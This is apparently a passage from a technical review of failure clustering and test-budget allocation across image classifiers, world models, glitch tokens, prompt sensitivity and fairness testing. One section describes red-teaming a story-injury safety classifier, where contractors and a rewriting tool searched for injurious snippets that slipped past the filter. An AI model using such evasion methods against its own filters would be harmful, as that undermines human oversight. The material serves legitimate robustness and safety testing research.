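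Images in a cluster therefore have something in common that matters to the network, but it may just be their labels. Because the clusters were formed partly from the correct and wrong labels, a cluster may consist mainly of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Adding many of these to the training data, labelled "cat", could make the network more likely to output "cat" whenever it gives the two labels similar scores. Accuracy on the held-out cats would then improve even if they looked nothing like the added ones. Most other clusters probably involve other pairs of labels, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would be a random group of errors with the same correct and wrong labels.

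The improvement on other clusters is also hard to interpret. Fixing one fault may partly fix related ones, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest. But these test images were all chosen because one particular network misclassified them, so a new training run would probably get some of them right even without extra images.

The ten clusters are also unusual, because an average ResNet20 cluster contains only about 20 errors. Taking 15% of those gives three images, too few for a useful test. The experiment shows nothing about the other 167 clusters, which include the rarer kinds of failure.

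Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the clusters to test whether more diverse test images expose more faults. They drew random sets of 100 to 1,000 images and measured each set's diversity by the volume that its feature vectors span. On three networks for digits and clothing and the 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, more diverse sets tended to contain errors from more clusters, but the rank correlation was only 0.25 to 0.39. In preliminary experiments, diversity did not correlate significantly with the share of images misclassified. Choosing diverse test images may therefore help a little in finding different kinds of failure, but it probably doesn't help in finding more failures.

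### Clusters that chance would produce

A clustering algorithm can find groups in almost any data. HDBSCAN reduces this problem somewhat because it can label points as isolated, but it will still find groups among failures if the images themselves are grouped. The clustering hypothesis requires failures to be closer together than a random sample of the same images.

In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) link similar images, for example when each is among the other's nearest neighbours in feature space, then remove every image that the classifier gets right. They define a failure pattern as a connected group of at least M remaining images. The user chooses M, and a larger M requires more evidence. This definition makes the role of chance easy to calculate.

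Suppose each image has ten links, and 10% of images fail, scattered at random. A failure then has one failing neighbour on average, and 65% of failures have at least one, so with M = 2 about 65% of failures would belong to a "pattern" by chance. With a failure rate of 0.1%, only 1% of failures would have a failing neighbour, so a modest number of linked pairs would be good evidence of clustering. A tester can estimate how much grouping chance would produce in real data by shuffling the "right" and "wrong" results among the images and counting the groups again.

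*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) has a suitable control because it keeps the correctly classified images. Its method, Barlow, takes features from a network trained to resist adversarial changes, since people find such features easier to interpret. Barlow then fits a small decision tree that divides the images of one class into groups with different error rates.

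Barlow was applied to a standard network and its training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The network misclassified 30.9% of all purse images. Its error rate was 41.8% on those where a feature that seems to represent the buckle was weak. These images accounted for 64% of all the purse errors, which implies an error rate of about 21% on the other purse images. Each group has roughly 600 to 700 images, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, even though Barlow searched many features to find it.

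Singla and colleagues also average the groups' error rates, weighting each rate by the group's share of the errors. If the neighbours of an image are the other images in its group, this average is λ. For purses it is 34.3%, compared with a failure rate θ of 30.9%, so the lift is only 1.11. The errors cluster only weakly at this scale. Errors on purses are not rare, so the lift could not exceed 3.2. Each group also covers about half of the class, and smaller groups might have a higher lift.

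Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera, and tested whether clustering could recover those causes. They compared 99 combinations of feature extraction, compression and clustering on six tasks, including gaze detection and detecting children left in cars. With the best combinations, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause on average, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The methods also worked for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failing images.

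This answers part of the objection, because the clusters matched causes that Attaoui and colleagues knew independently. But a dark picture looks different from a bright one, so these causes should be fairly easy to separate by appearance. Natural failures may have causes that aren't visible in this way. High purity also doesn't show how a method behaves when the failures have no common cause.

### Maps of failure probability

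In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) placed failures on maps whose axes are features that people can name. For handwritten digits, three of them looked at examples and proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a way to calculate each feature that agreed with their own ratings. Counting bright pixels worked well enough for boldness, with a correlation of 0.67, but their best measure of smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature.

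DeepHyperion stores each digit as a set of curves, so a slightly changed digit still looks handwritten. Each cell of the map covers a narrow range of two features and keeps the image that the classifier gets most wrong or, if it gets none wrong, comes closest to getting wrong. The program picks a filled cell at random, changes its image slightly, and tests the result. It then puts the new image in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the classifier does better on the image already there.

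For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated images that failed. They marked a cell as high-risk if this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. All their starting images were fives. The classifier had a reported test accuracy of 99.8%, but each of the three digit maps had several high-risk regions. For instance, thin fives that leaned left were very likely to fail.

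These shares describe the images the program made, not digits in general. The program makes new images by slightly changing one that already fails or nearly fails, so many images in a cell may be variants of the same image. If variants of a failure usually fail too, the cell gets a high share, even if an unrelated five with the same slant and thickness would pass. Eight failures out of eight meet the criterion with a 95% interval, but that interval is calculated as if the variants were independent. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the problem. I think the maps are good evidence that small changes to a failing digit often give another failure, but weaker evidence that most digits in a high-risk cell fail.

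Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested a network that steers a simulated car. Two maps had clear high-risk regions, and both used the car's average position in its lane as a feature. A failure meant that the car left the lane, so a car that drives near the edge is close to failing almost by definition. The map based only on the shape of the road, which plotted the number of turns against the sharpest curve, had no high-risk region. Zohdinasab and colleagues take this as a sign that features of the car's behaviour may describe failures better. The result is less encouraging for a tester who has to choose roads in advance, because the car's average position is known only after the test.

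### Searching a world model for bad forecasts

Shi and colleagues compared directed search with random search on the same inputs, then tested inputs near the worst cases. Their main experiment used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal. They tested a world model rather than a classifier, so a failure was a large forecasting error instead of a wrong label.

An input gives the horizontal and vertical starting positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Each of these six coordinates can take five values, which makes 15,625 combinations. Shi and colleagues removed those where the block was too close to the agent or the goal, which left 12,016. They ran each tested input with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest forecasting errors. Inputs where little happened received a penalty. They counted a score of at least 1.60 as a failure.

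BasinLens, the method of Shi and colleagues, begins with three random starts. After each test, it fits a Gaussian process, which is a smooth surface through the scores so far with an estimate of uncertainty at every untested point. It then collects promising starts from anywhere on the grid, adds those that differ in one coordinate from any of the four worst starts found so far, and tests the most promising one. Shi and colleagues compared this mix of wide and local search with a search that used only the Gaussian process.

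With 64 tests, BasinLens found a failure in 54.7% of its 64 runs, the Gaussian process alone in 40.6%, and random search in 10.9%. The difference between BasinLens and random search is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain BasinLens's lead over the Gaussian process (p = 0.061). The Gaussian process also relies on nearby starts having similar scores, so its higher success rate than random search supports a form of clustering.

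Random runs of 64 draws succeeded 10.9% of the time, so the discovery formula gives a failure rate θ of about 0.18%, or some 22 of the 12,016 starts. Only seven runs succeeded, so the true number could easily be half or twice that. At the estimated rate, random search would need about 440 tests to match BasinLens's success rate with 64.

That is a sevenfold reduction, much more than the twofold limit for methods that only spread their tests out. Shi and colleagues had a score for every start, so their search could use a bad forecast to look for a worse one, even if the first was not bad enough to count as a failure.

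The size of the advantage depends on the threshold. Averaged over 16 thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65, the success rates were 57.2% for BasinLens, 47.4% for the Gaussian process and 25.5% for random search. The methods' mean worst scores differed much less, at 1.572, 1.547 and 1.512 respectively. BasinLens's lead over the Gaussian process was statistically significant on both measures.

A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will partly pick noise, so Shi and colleagues retested their results with new seeds. On a smaller grid of 576 starts, 24 of the starts that BasinLens had selected were still modestly worse than the simulator's default start, averaging 1.311 compared with 1.186.

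The neighbourhood test used a third grid, of 3,510 starts. Shi and colleagues took the eight worst starts that BasinLens had found, eight with middling scores and eight at random. They ran each start, and every valid neighbour one grid step away in a single coordinate, with new seeds. The average score was 1.252 around the worst starts, 0.608 around the middling ones and 0.546 around the random ones. A grid step is about 100 pixels, so the forecasts were poor over a wide area.

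This is the best control among these studies because it compares the surroundings of bad cases with those of ordinary ones. It still does not give a λ. The average of 1.252 is well below the 1.60 that counted as a failure on the larger grid, so many neighbours may have been bad without reaching 1.60. The eight worst starts may also be close to one another, in which case they would be evidence of one bad region, not of a general tendency for failures to cluster.

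### Where random search kept up

BasinLens had no clear advantage when the inputs were simpler or the targets less rare. On a set of inputs that varied in a single factor, the Gaussian process found one of the worst 2% in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens in 86.7%. With 32 tests on a grid of 431 combinations, random search found one of the worst 5% in 82.8% of runs and standard BasinLens in 80.3%. Two variants designed for such grids reached about 96%.

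Random search was likely to do well here because the worst 5% of the 431 combinations is about 22, and 32 random draws without repeats have roughly an 82% chance of including at least one of them. A directed method can improve on this by at most 18 percentage points. In four studies with Atari games, where the inputs included opening moves, random search or the Gaussian process did best. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing one coordinate at a time helps most when the coordinates mean different things and interact. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate the reason because the models and tasks also differed between these experiments.

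An older comparison on image classifiers favoured random sampling more strongly. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, trained a generator that turns 32 numbers and a class label into a picture. The label serves as the presumed correct answer for the picture. The 32 numbers specify a point in the generator's latent space, where similar pictures tend to be close together.

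Byun and colleagues chose the 32 numbers either at random from a normal distribution or with a directed search, which moved a swarm of candidates towards pictures the classifier was uncertain about. The search also favoured numbers near the centre of the distribution, where pictures should look more realistic. Both methods ran until they had 1,000 failures, and a person then removed pictures that were unrealistic or had the wrong label.

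| Images and method | Pictures generated | Time | Valid failures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Digits, directed | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Clothing, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Clothing, directed | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

Random sampling was faster than directed search and gave more valid failures on both datasets. It produced almost seven times as many valid failures per minute for digits and four times as many for clothing. On an automatic measure of realism, random sampling did slightly better for digits and directed search did slightly better for clothing.

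Directed search generated digits that were failures about 30% of the time, compared with 0.33% for random sampling, a ratio of 90. For clothing, where failures were common, the ratio was only 3.4. Directed search needed fewer pictures to find each failure, but this did not save time, because measuring the classifier's uncertainty takes far more computation than checking its answer. Each picture from the directed digit search took about 280 times as long as a random one.

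The swarm searched for uncertainty and did not start from known failures, so the experiment does not test local search. The program also discarded any failure too close to an earlier one with the same label, which would remove much of what a local search finds. The experiment covered only simple greyscale pictures, because the generators for colour photographs and runway images were not good enough. Generators have improved a great deal since 2020, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

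The ranking also depends on where the labels come from. In Byun and colleagues' experiment the generator provided them, so a person had to look at only the 1,000 failures, at about 1.7 seconds per digit. Without those labels, someone would have had to look at every picture. At the same speed, that would take 142 hours for the random digits and 1.6 hours for the digits from directed search. Random sampling would then yield about five valid failures per hour, and directed search more than 150.

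## Does the same hold for text?

A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter, but words have no comparable scale. Changing one letter, replacing one word and rewriting a whole sentence can each count as a small change, and each gives a different set of neighbours. The correct label is also less stable than it is for images, because a single word can turn praise into criticism, while a picture of a cat with faint noise added is still a picture of a cat.

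### One sentence and its neighbours

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative if it contains a word from a list that includes "dull", "boring" and "awful", and positive otherwise. It labels "The plot is never dull" negative. The correct label is positive, so this is a failure. The local failure rate λ depends on what the tester counts as a neighbour:

| Neighbourhood | Neighbours that fail | Neighbours that pass | λ |
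|---|---|---|---|
| Change one letter | 350, such as "The plat is never dull" | 100, such as "The plot is never dulk" | 78% |
| Replace one word | "The story is never dull"; "The dialogue is never dull"; "The plot is never funny" | "The plot is always dull"; "The plot is often dull"; "The plot is never slow" | 50% |
| Paraphrase | "Not once does the plot get dull" | "The plot holds your attention throughout"; "The story keeps moving"; "The plot is always gripping" | 25% |

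The sentence has 18 letters, and each can change to 25 others, which gives 450 neighbours. The classifier no longer detects "dull" only if the change falls in that word. The calculation treats every changed word as a misspelling that a reader would still understand. The other two rows use a handful of examples, and a different selection would change the percentages.

The classifier still labels "The plot is always dull" negative, but that label is now correct, so the sentence passes. "The plot is never funny" fails in the opposite direction, because it is a complaint and the classifier labels it positive. A program that treated the correct label as unchanged would misjudge both, so a person has to check any neighbour whose meaning may have changed.

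Testers can also measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to texts. The nearest reviews might include "The story is never dull", which fails, and "The plot is dull", which passes. The share of failures among the nearest reviews depends on the model that supplies the embeddings.

Testers also need θ to calculate the lift and, as with images, have to estimate it from a collection of real texts. A high lift can come from a single defect. For example, all 350 failing misspellings fail because the classifier ignores "never".

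### Glitch tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own embedding. A glitch token is a token that makes a model misbehave, for example by returning a different string when a user asks it to repeat the token. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), "fortawesome" led a model to describe a fort-building game, but the model correctly described an icon library when the name was written "fort awesome". *GlitchPatch* also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

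These models make a good test of clustering, although they are not classifiers in the usual sense. Tang and colleagues examined vocabularies of between 32,000 and 262,144 entries, so a tester can run every entry and count the failures exactly.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, an early report on glitch tokens from 2023, describes them as gathering in a few clusters of their own. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins found that glitch tokens were the closest to the average of all embeddings in two models, but tended to be as far from it as possible in a third. They also found glitch tokens among the nearest neighbours of almost any token. This can happen in spaces with many dimensions, where a few points become neighbours of nearly all the others. Finding glitch tokens near another glitch token is therefore weak evidence of clustering unless glitch tokens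 are rarer near ordinary tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. On a two-dimensional map of one model's embeddings, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. Li and colleagues built a search tool, GlitchHunter, around this observation:

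1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster.
4. Keep the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat with the remaining tokens until no more clusters drop out.

Across eight models, GlitchHunter found 63% of the glitch tokens while processing 27% as much text as testing the whole vocabulary would require. Testing a random 27% of the vocabulary would find about 27% of them, so clustering improved the yield by a factor of about 2.4. Li and colleagues also report that 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter returned were real glitch tokens. This figure is hard to interpret because the published algorithm returns whole clusters after testing only a sample of each. If the program tested every token before returning it, the figure would be high whether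 or not glitch tokens cluster.

A simpler method in the same experiment gives clearer evidence. It divided each vocabulary into 50 clusters and returned the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space. Glitch tokens made up 16% to 61% of that cluster, depending on the model. The published counts imply that they made up 0.7% to 8.2% of the full vocabularies, so they were about 2 to 35 times as common in the central cluster.

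### Why the tokens group together

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to a mismatch in training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens almost never occur in training and the model has little opportunity to adjust their embeddings. In many models, the input embedding of an unused token either keeps its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so these tokens end up in the same part of the embedding space.

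Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo, an open model whose training data is public. They ranked its tokens by how suspicious their embeddings looked and tested the top 2%, then tested the whole vocabulary for comparison. In the whole vocabulary, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed (0.39%). Among the 993 most suspicious tokens, 175 failed (17.6%). This group contained 92% of all failures, and its failure rate was 46 times that of the whole vocabulary.

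Land and Bartolo did not measure the surroundings of each failure, so that ratio is not quite a lift. It is more useful than a lift for finding a first failure, because the tester can start with the shortest embeddings and needs no seed. However, an unusual embedding does not always mean a failure. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) ranks tokens without running the model. For one small model, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which looked like redundant entries rather than true glitch tokens.

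### Later tests of GlitchHunter

GlitchHunter did much worse when other researchers ran it. Across the five models in *GlitchProber* (2024), it found only 26.5% of the glitch tokens and took 29% as long as an exhaustive test. Random testing for the same time would have found slightly more. GlitchHunter did better than random testing on Llama 2 and Mistral but worse on Qwen, Gemma and Yi. It spent part of its running time on clustering, so it might compare better if only tests of the model were counted. *GlitchProber*'s own method trains a classifier on the model's internal activity for a random 10% of tokens. It found 64.5% of the glitch tokens in less than 6% of the exhaustive time.

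*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on ten models. Of the first 2,000 tokens that each method proposed, an average of 93 were glitch tokens for GlitchHunter, 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking, and 980 for GlitchMiner, the paper's own method. GlitchHunter produces clusters rather than a ranking, so the 2,000-token limit may put it at a disadvantage.

GlitchMiner is a local search. From its current token, it considers the 32 nearest tokens in embedding space and uses the gradient to estimate which would leave the model most uncertain about the next token. It tests the eight most promising and moves to the one with the highest measured uncertainty. The search found fewer glitch tokens when it was not restricted to nearby tokens, and generally fewer as the neighbourhood grew. But Wu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which gives accurate estimates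 only over short distances, so the result does not show that the failures cluster. GlitchMiner also found only 11% more glitch tokens than a fixed ranking with no local search.

### The same failures, measured in text

Glitch tokens look less clustered when the tester changes the text instead of moving through embedding space. A single space was enough to fix "fortawesome". Rumbelow and Watkins do list families of glitch tokens with similar spellings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "GoldMagikarp". But in one of the models that Tang and colleagues tested, "rastructure" is a glitch token while "Infrastructure" is normal.

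Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten models for repetition, spelling and length. Between 12% and 20% of entries failed at least one test. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed failures in only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, mainly because they defined failure much more narrowly. For each glitch token, Tang and colleagues then searched for the best way to split the same text into different tokens, which fixed 85% of them.

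Searching for the best repair exaggerates how easily failures disappear. For three of the models, Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule of replacing each glitch token with the two pieces it was built from. This repaired 38% to 44% of the tokens, so λ for this kind of neighbour is between 56% and 62%. Dividing λ by each vocabulary's failure rate gives a lift of about 4 to 5. Splitting normal tokens in the same way would give a fairer baseline, because splitting can also cause failures. For instance, the model failed on "Infrastructure" when it received the word in three pieces.

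### Changes of format and wording

A language model's errors on ordinary questions can also come and go with small changes to the prompt, the text a user gives it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a gap of 76 percentage points in accuracy between two formats with the same meaning. The model must have answered at least 76% of the questions wrongly in the worse format and correctly in the better one, so at most 24% of the failures in the worse format can also occur in the better one.

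The same result implies strong clustering if the tester keeps the format and changes the question. In the worse format, at least 76% of questions fail, so most new questions would produce another failure. The 76-point gap is the largest that the original researchers found, so a typical change of format would matter less.

Tiny changes to a prompt can have large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 11 classification tasks in which adding a space or a polite phrase could change the model's predictions.

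*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares seven kinds of prompt change on 11 models. Changes that affected more tokens were more likely to cause sensitivity, so distance matters to some extent. The position of a change also mattered. In two model families, smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt and larger models to changes in the first half. So for a model, two prompts that each differ from the original by one word may be at very different distances from it.

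Paraphrases had a smaller effect in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025). Two models with about seven billion parameters answered multiple-choice science questions, and paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by 6 to 10 points. A fall in accuracy does not determine λ, because paraphrasing can both create and remove errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of the original questions wrong and 16% of the paraphrased ones. If e is the original error rate and c is the share of correct answers that become wrong, then

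eλ + (1 − e)c = 0.16.

With e = 0.10, λ could be 100% if c is 6.7%, or 0% if c is 17.8%. In this experiment, some wrong answers became right and some right answers became wrong, so λ was below 100%, but calculating it requires the results for individual questions.

Not every behaviour depends on wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of two things they would deal with first, for example a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Across 262 matched prompts and four models, paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. The researchers excluded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, which probably removed some that changed the meaning. However, individual answers could still have switched in opposite directions without changing the overall rate.

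Strings that someone has optimised to make a model fail tend to be fragile as well, and often stop working after small edits.

### A classifier whose failures were too rare to sample

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter a story generator's output. Each input, or snippet, consisted of three sentences from a story and a proposed fourth. The classifier had to block the fourth sentence if it introduced an injury to any character, and only a person could supply the correct label. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

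Ziegler and colleagues used a very cautious threshold, blocking any snippet that scored above about 0.2%. This also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. They trained four versions of the classifier, adding a new set of deliberately difficult examples to the training data each time. They then collected 100,033 ordinary snippets, and people judged that 2,447 of them contained an injury. One version of the classifier missed three of these, and each of the others missed two.

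A failure rate of about one in 50,000 snippets is too low for this sample to rank the versions. If a new version halved the rate, the tester would need separate random samples of about 2.3 million labelled snippets per version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Samples of that size would produce about 46 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one.

Ziegler and colleagues instead paid contractors to search for failures. In the first round, the contractors wrote their own snippets and could submit one if the classifier scored it below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept five to ten paraphrases of each that the classifier still accepted.

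This second round was a local search by paraphrase. People judged that 21% of the accepted paraphrases in the training data contained an injury. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained one even before filtering, so failures were far more common near known failures than elsewhere. The 21% leaves out every paraphrase that the classifier blocked, so it is not λ. Later labels confirmed an injury in only 46% of the contractors' own snippets, which were the seeds, so many of the harmless paraphrases came from harmless originals. Some others had probably lost the injury in rewording.

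In the third round, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The contractor had to keep the injury in the text while bringing the score down. Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long it took on average to find one failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
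| Before training on difficult examples | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The extra training doubled the time needed to find a failure, an improvement the random sample could not have detected. If each snippet takes ten seconds to read and label, random sampling would take about 139 hours to find one failure. This comparison overstates the advantage of directed search, because contractors only had to bring the score below 5%, about 25 times the threshold used on the random sample. The stricter filter would have blocked some of the failures they found.

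The remaining failures also seemed less serious to one researcher, who rated only ten snippets for each version without knowing which version they came from. The worst snippet that got past the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that got past the final version implied only that a character's father had died. Most of the final version's failures also got past the earlier versions, so the training had probably left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

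The time to find a failure depends on who is searching. Members of the research team used different strategies from the contractors and found more blatant injuries that the classifier missed. A longer search time therefore shows that a classifier is harder to defeat by one method, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure very low failure rates, and researchers have since developed methods to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

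## How should a budget be divided between wide sampling and local search?

Suppose a tester can run 100,000 tests, the failure rate θ is 0.001 and the local failure rate λ is 0.2. If all the tests are uniform draws, the tester can expect 100 failures. If only 50,000 are uniform draws, they find about 50 failures, which become seeds for local search. The other 50,000 tests allow 1,000 local tests around each seed, and a fifth of those fail, which adds about 10,000 failures. The total is about 10,050, roughly a hundred times as many as uniform sampling alone would find. This assumes that λ stays at 0.2 throughout each local search and that no test repeats another.

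Suppose the failures form ten regions. A uniform draw hits the largest with probability 0.00091 and each of the other nine with probability 0.00001. In 100,000 uniform draws, the tester is almost certain to hit the large region and has a 63% chance of hitting any given small one, so the expected number of regions found is 1 + 9 × 0.63, or 6.7. With 50,000 draws, the chance for each small region falls to 39% and the expected number to 4.5. Using the other half of the budget for local search doesn't recover the missed regions, because local search only finds more failures in the seed's region. A tester who stops sampling at the first seed and uses the remaining budget to search around it will find only one region, which is the largest in 91% of cases.

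Many plans lie between these extremes. With k local tests per seed, a budget of B tests allows B/(1 + θk) uniform draws, and local search finds λk further failures per seed.

| Local tests per seed | Uniform draws | Expected failures | Expected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 90,909 | 1,909 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 10,050 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 18,191 | 1.8 |
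| All remaining tests, after the first seed | about 1,000 | about 19,800 | 1 |

A little local search is well worth doing here. With 100 local tests per seed, the tester finds 19 times as many failures. This leaves 9% fewer uniform draws and reduces the average number of regions found by only a third of a region. Beyond that, each increase in failures reduces the number of regions by more.

The best division therefore depends on the aim. All five plans are the same for finding a first failure, because each begins with uniform draws until something fails. The simple formula for estimating θ uses only the uniform draws, so the margin of error is about 20% of θ when all the tests are uniform and about 28% when half are.

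### More seeds or more steps?

Most tools that search for discriminatory inputs spend nearly all their effort on local search. A typical setting allows ten attempts to turn a record into a failure, followed by 1,000 local steps. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) questioned this division. It fixed the product of seeds and local steps at 100,000 and ran three gradient-based tools, EIDIG, ADF and NeuronFair. NeuronFair calculates gradients only for neurons it identifies as biased.

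| Seeds × steps per seed | EIDIG | ADF | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 15,438 | 17,694 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 19,332 | 21,623 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 23,058 | 25,341 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 24,834 | 27,525 | 20,984 |

Searching from 500 seeds for 200 steps each found 56% to 61% more failures than searching from 100 seeds for 1,000 steps each. Dividing the totals by the number of seeds suggests why. EIDIG found about 50 failures per seed in 200 steps but only 154 in 1,000. If all the seeds were about equally good, 25% of the first 200 steps found a new failure, compared with 12% of the last 500. The search was either using up the failures near each seed or drifting away from them.

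The comparison leaves out the tests needed to find the seeds. Quan and colleagues ignore them because ten attempts are few next to 1,000 steps, but that is only fair if the attempts usually succeed. Under uniform sampling, a seed takes 1/θ draws on average:

| Failure rate θ | Draws to find 100 seeds | Draws to find 500 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

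At θ = 0.1%, EIDIG would have needed 200,000 tests in all to find its 15,438 failures from 100 seeds, and 600,000 to find its 24,834 failures from 500 seeds. The share of tests that find a failure is then 7.7% with 100 seeds and 4.1% with 500, so the ranking reverses. For the three tools, the two settings have equal shares when finding a seed takes between 161 and 179 tests, or at a θ of about 0.6%.

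These tools do not sample uniformly, so they find seeds faster than that. ADF made up to ten attempts on each of 1,000 records. On the census models before any repair, it found 429 seeds, or at most 23 attempts per seed, so ignoring those attempts makes little difference. Ignoring them matters most for the fairest models, whose failures are rare. For models retrained on extra copies of each record with the protected attribute altered, ADF found 71 seeds in the census data, which could be as many as 141 attempts per seed. In the COMPAS data on reoffending it found only four, which could be as many as 2,500 attempts per seed.

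### Many seeds and a crude local search

Quan and colleagues used their result to design GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing), which puts its effort into finding seeds:

1. Group the training records into four clusters and choose 1,000 records from them.
2. Make 100 variants of each record by changing unprotected attributes by up to five units.
3. Score each variant by how much the model's output changes when only the protected attributes change.
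4. If any variants fail, keep them all as seeds. Otherwise, combine high-scoring variants, change a few attributes at random and try again, for up to ten rounds.
5. From each seed, take up to 1,000 random steps of one unit in one unprotected attribute, and go back to the last failure whenever a step lands on a pass.

The last step keeps the search inside the failure region, whereas the walk in the printed Aequitas algorithm carries on from passes too.

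On unrepaired models, GRFT found an average of 358,843 failures in 68 seconds. EIDIG, the next best, found 145,420 in more than three hours. GRFT came first for all but two combinations of dataset and attributes in Quan and colleagues' table, although they write that it came first for every one. For age in the bank-marketing data, GRFT found 138,389 failures and EIDIG found 257,761. For age and race together in the census data, GRFT found 285,600 and EIDIG found 324,551.

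GRFT's advantage is mainly speed. It found nine times as many seeds as EIDIG on the unrepaired models, but it may test 100 variants in each round where EIDIG tests one, so it could easily have found fewer seeds per test. It is fast because it calculates no gradients and can run many records through the model at once. When Quan and colleagues replaced its random local steps with EIDIG's guided ones, the same number of steps produced 23,039 failures instead of 13,079, but took 706 seconds instead of 1.8. The random steps are clearly better for a tester who runs a small model on their own computer. The guided steps would be better for a tester who pays for each query, but they require access to the model's internals.

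A large number of seeds may cover only a few regions, because GRFT can take dozens of seeds from variants of a single record, and these probably lie close together. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that making the failures more diverse remains an open problem. When they applied GRFT to photographs of faces, they left out the local phase because the failures it found would have differed from the seeds by only a few pixels and done little to make the classifier fairer.

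Du and Chen describe the usual goal of fairness testing as finding as many distinct discriminatory inputs as possible. Their largest input space has 4.13 × 10^15 inputs, so even a failure rate of one in a million would leave about four billion failures to find. Finding 300,000 of them reveals hardly more of the problem than finding 100,000. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) makes the count look even less useful. Its method, BoxQTE, maps the parts of the input space where a tree ensemble discriminates, then draws as many failures from the map as the user wants. On a credit model with a fairness score of 0.9996, it produced 999,987 failures in 32 seconds, a total set by the number of inputs it drew. The best competing tool found at most 1,930 in an hour.

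### When to leave a region

The results for EIDIG suggest that a search should leave a seed once its yield has fallen far enough. To work out when, treat the search as a series of cycles. Each cycle takes 1/θ uniform draws on average to find a seed, followed by k local tests that find y(k) new failures. The average yield of a cycle is

R = (1 + y(k)) / (1/θ + k).

One more local test raises this average if its chance of finding a new failure is above R, and lowers it otherwise. The tester should therefore stop the local search when its current yield of new failures per test falls below R, the yield of starting afresh. The marginal value theorem in ecology is a similar rule for animals that feed in patches.

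Suppose there are 200 failures within reach of each seed. The yield starts at 20% and falls as the search uses them up, so that after k tests it is 0.2e^(−k/1,000). The best time to leave depends heavily on θ:

| Failure rate θ | Average draws to find a seed | Leave after | Yield on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 401 local tests | 13.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,139 local tests | 6.4% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2,606 local tests | 1.5% |

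When failures are rare, a tester should continue a local search with a poor yield for much longer, because finding a new seed takes many draws. A fixed limit of 1,000 local steps is too high for the first row and too low for the last.

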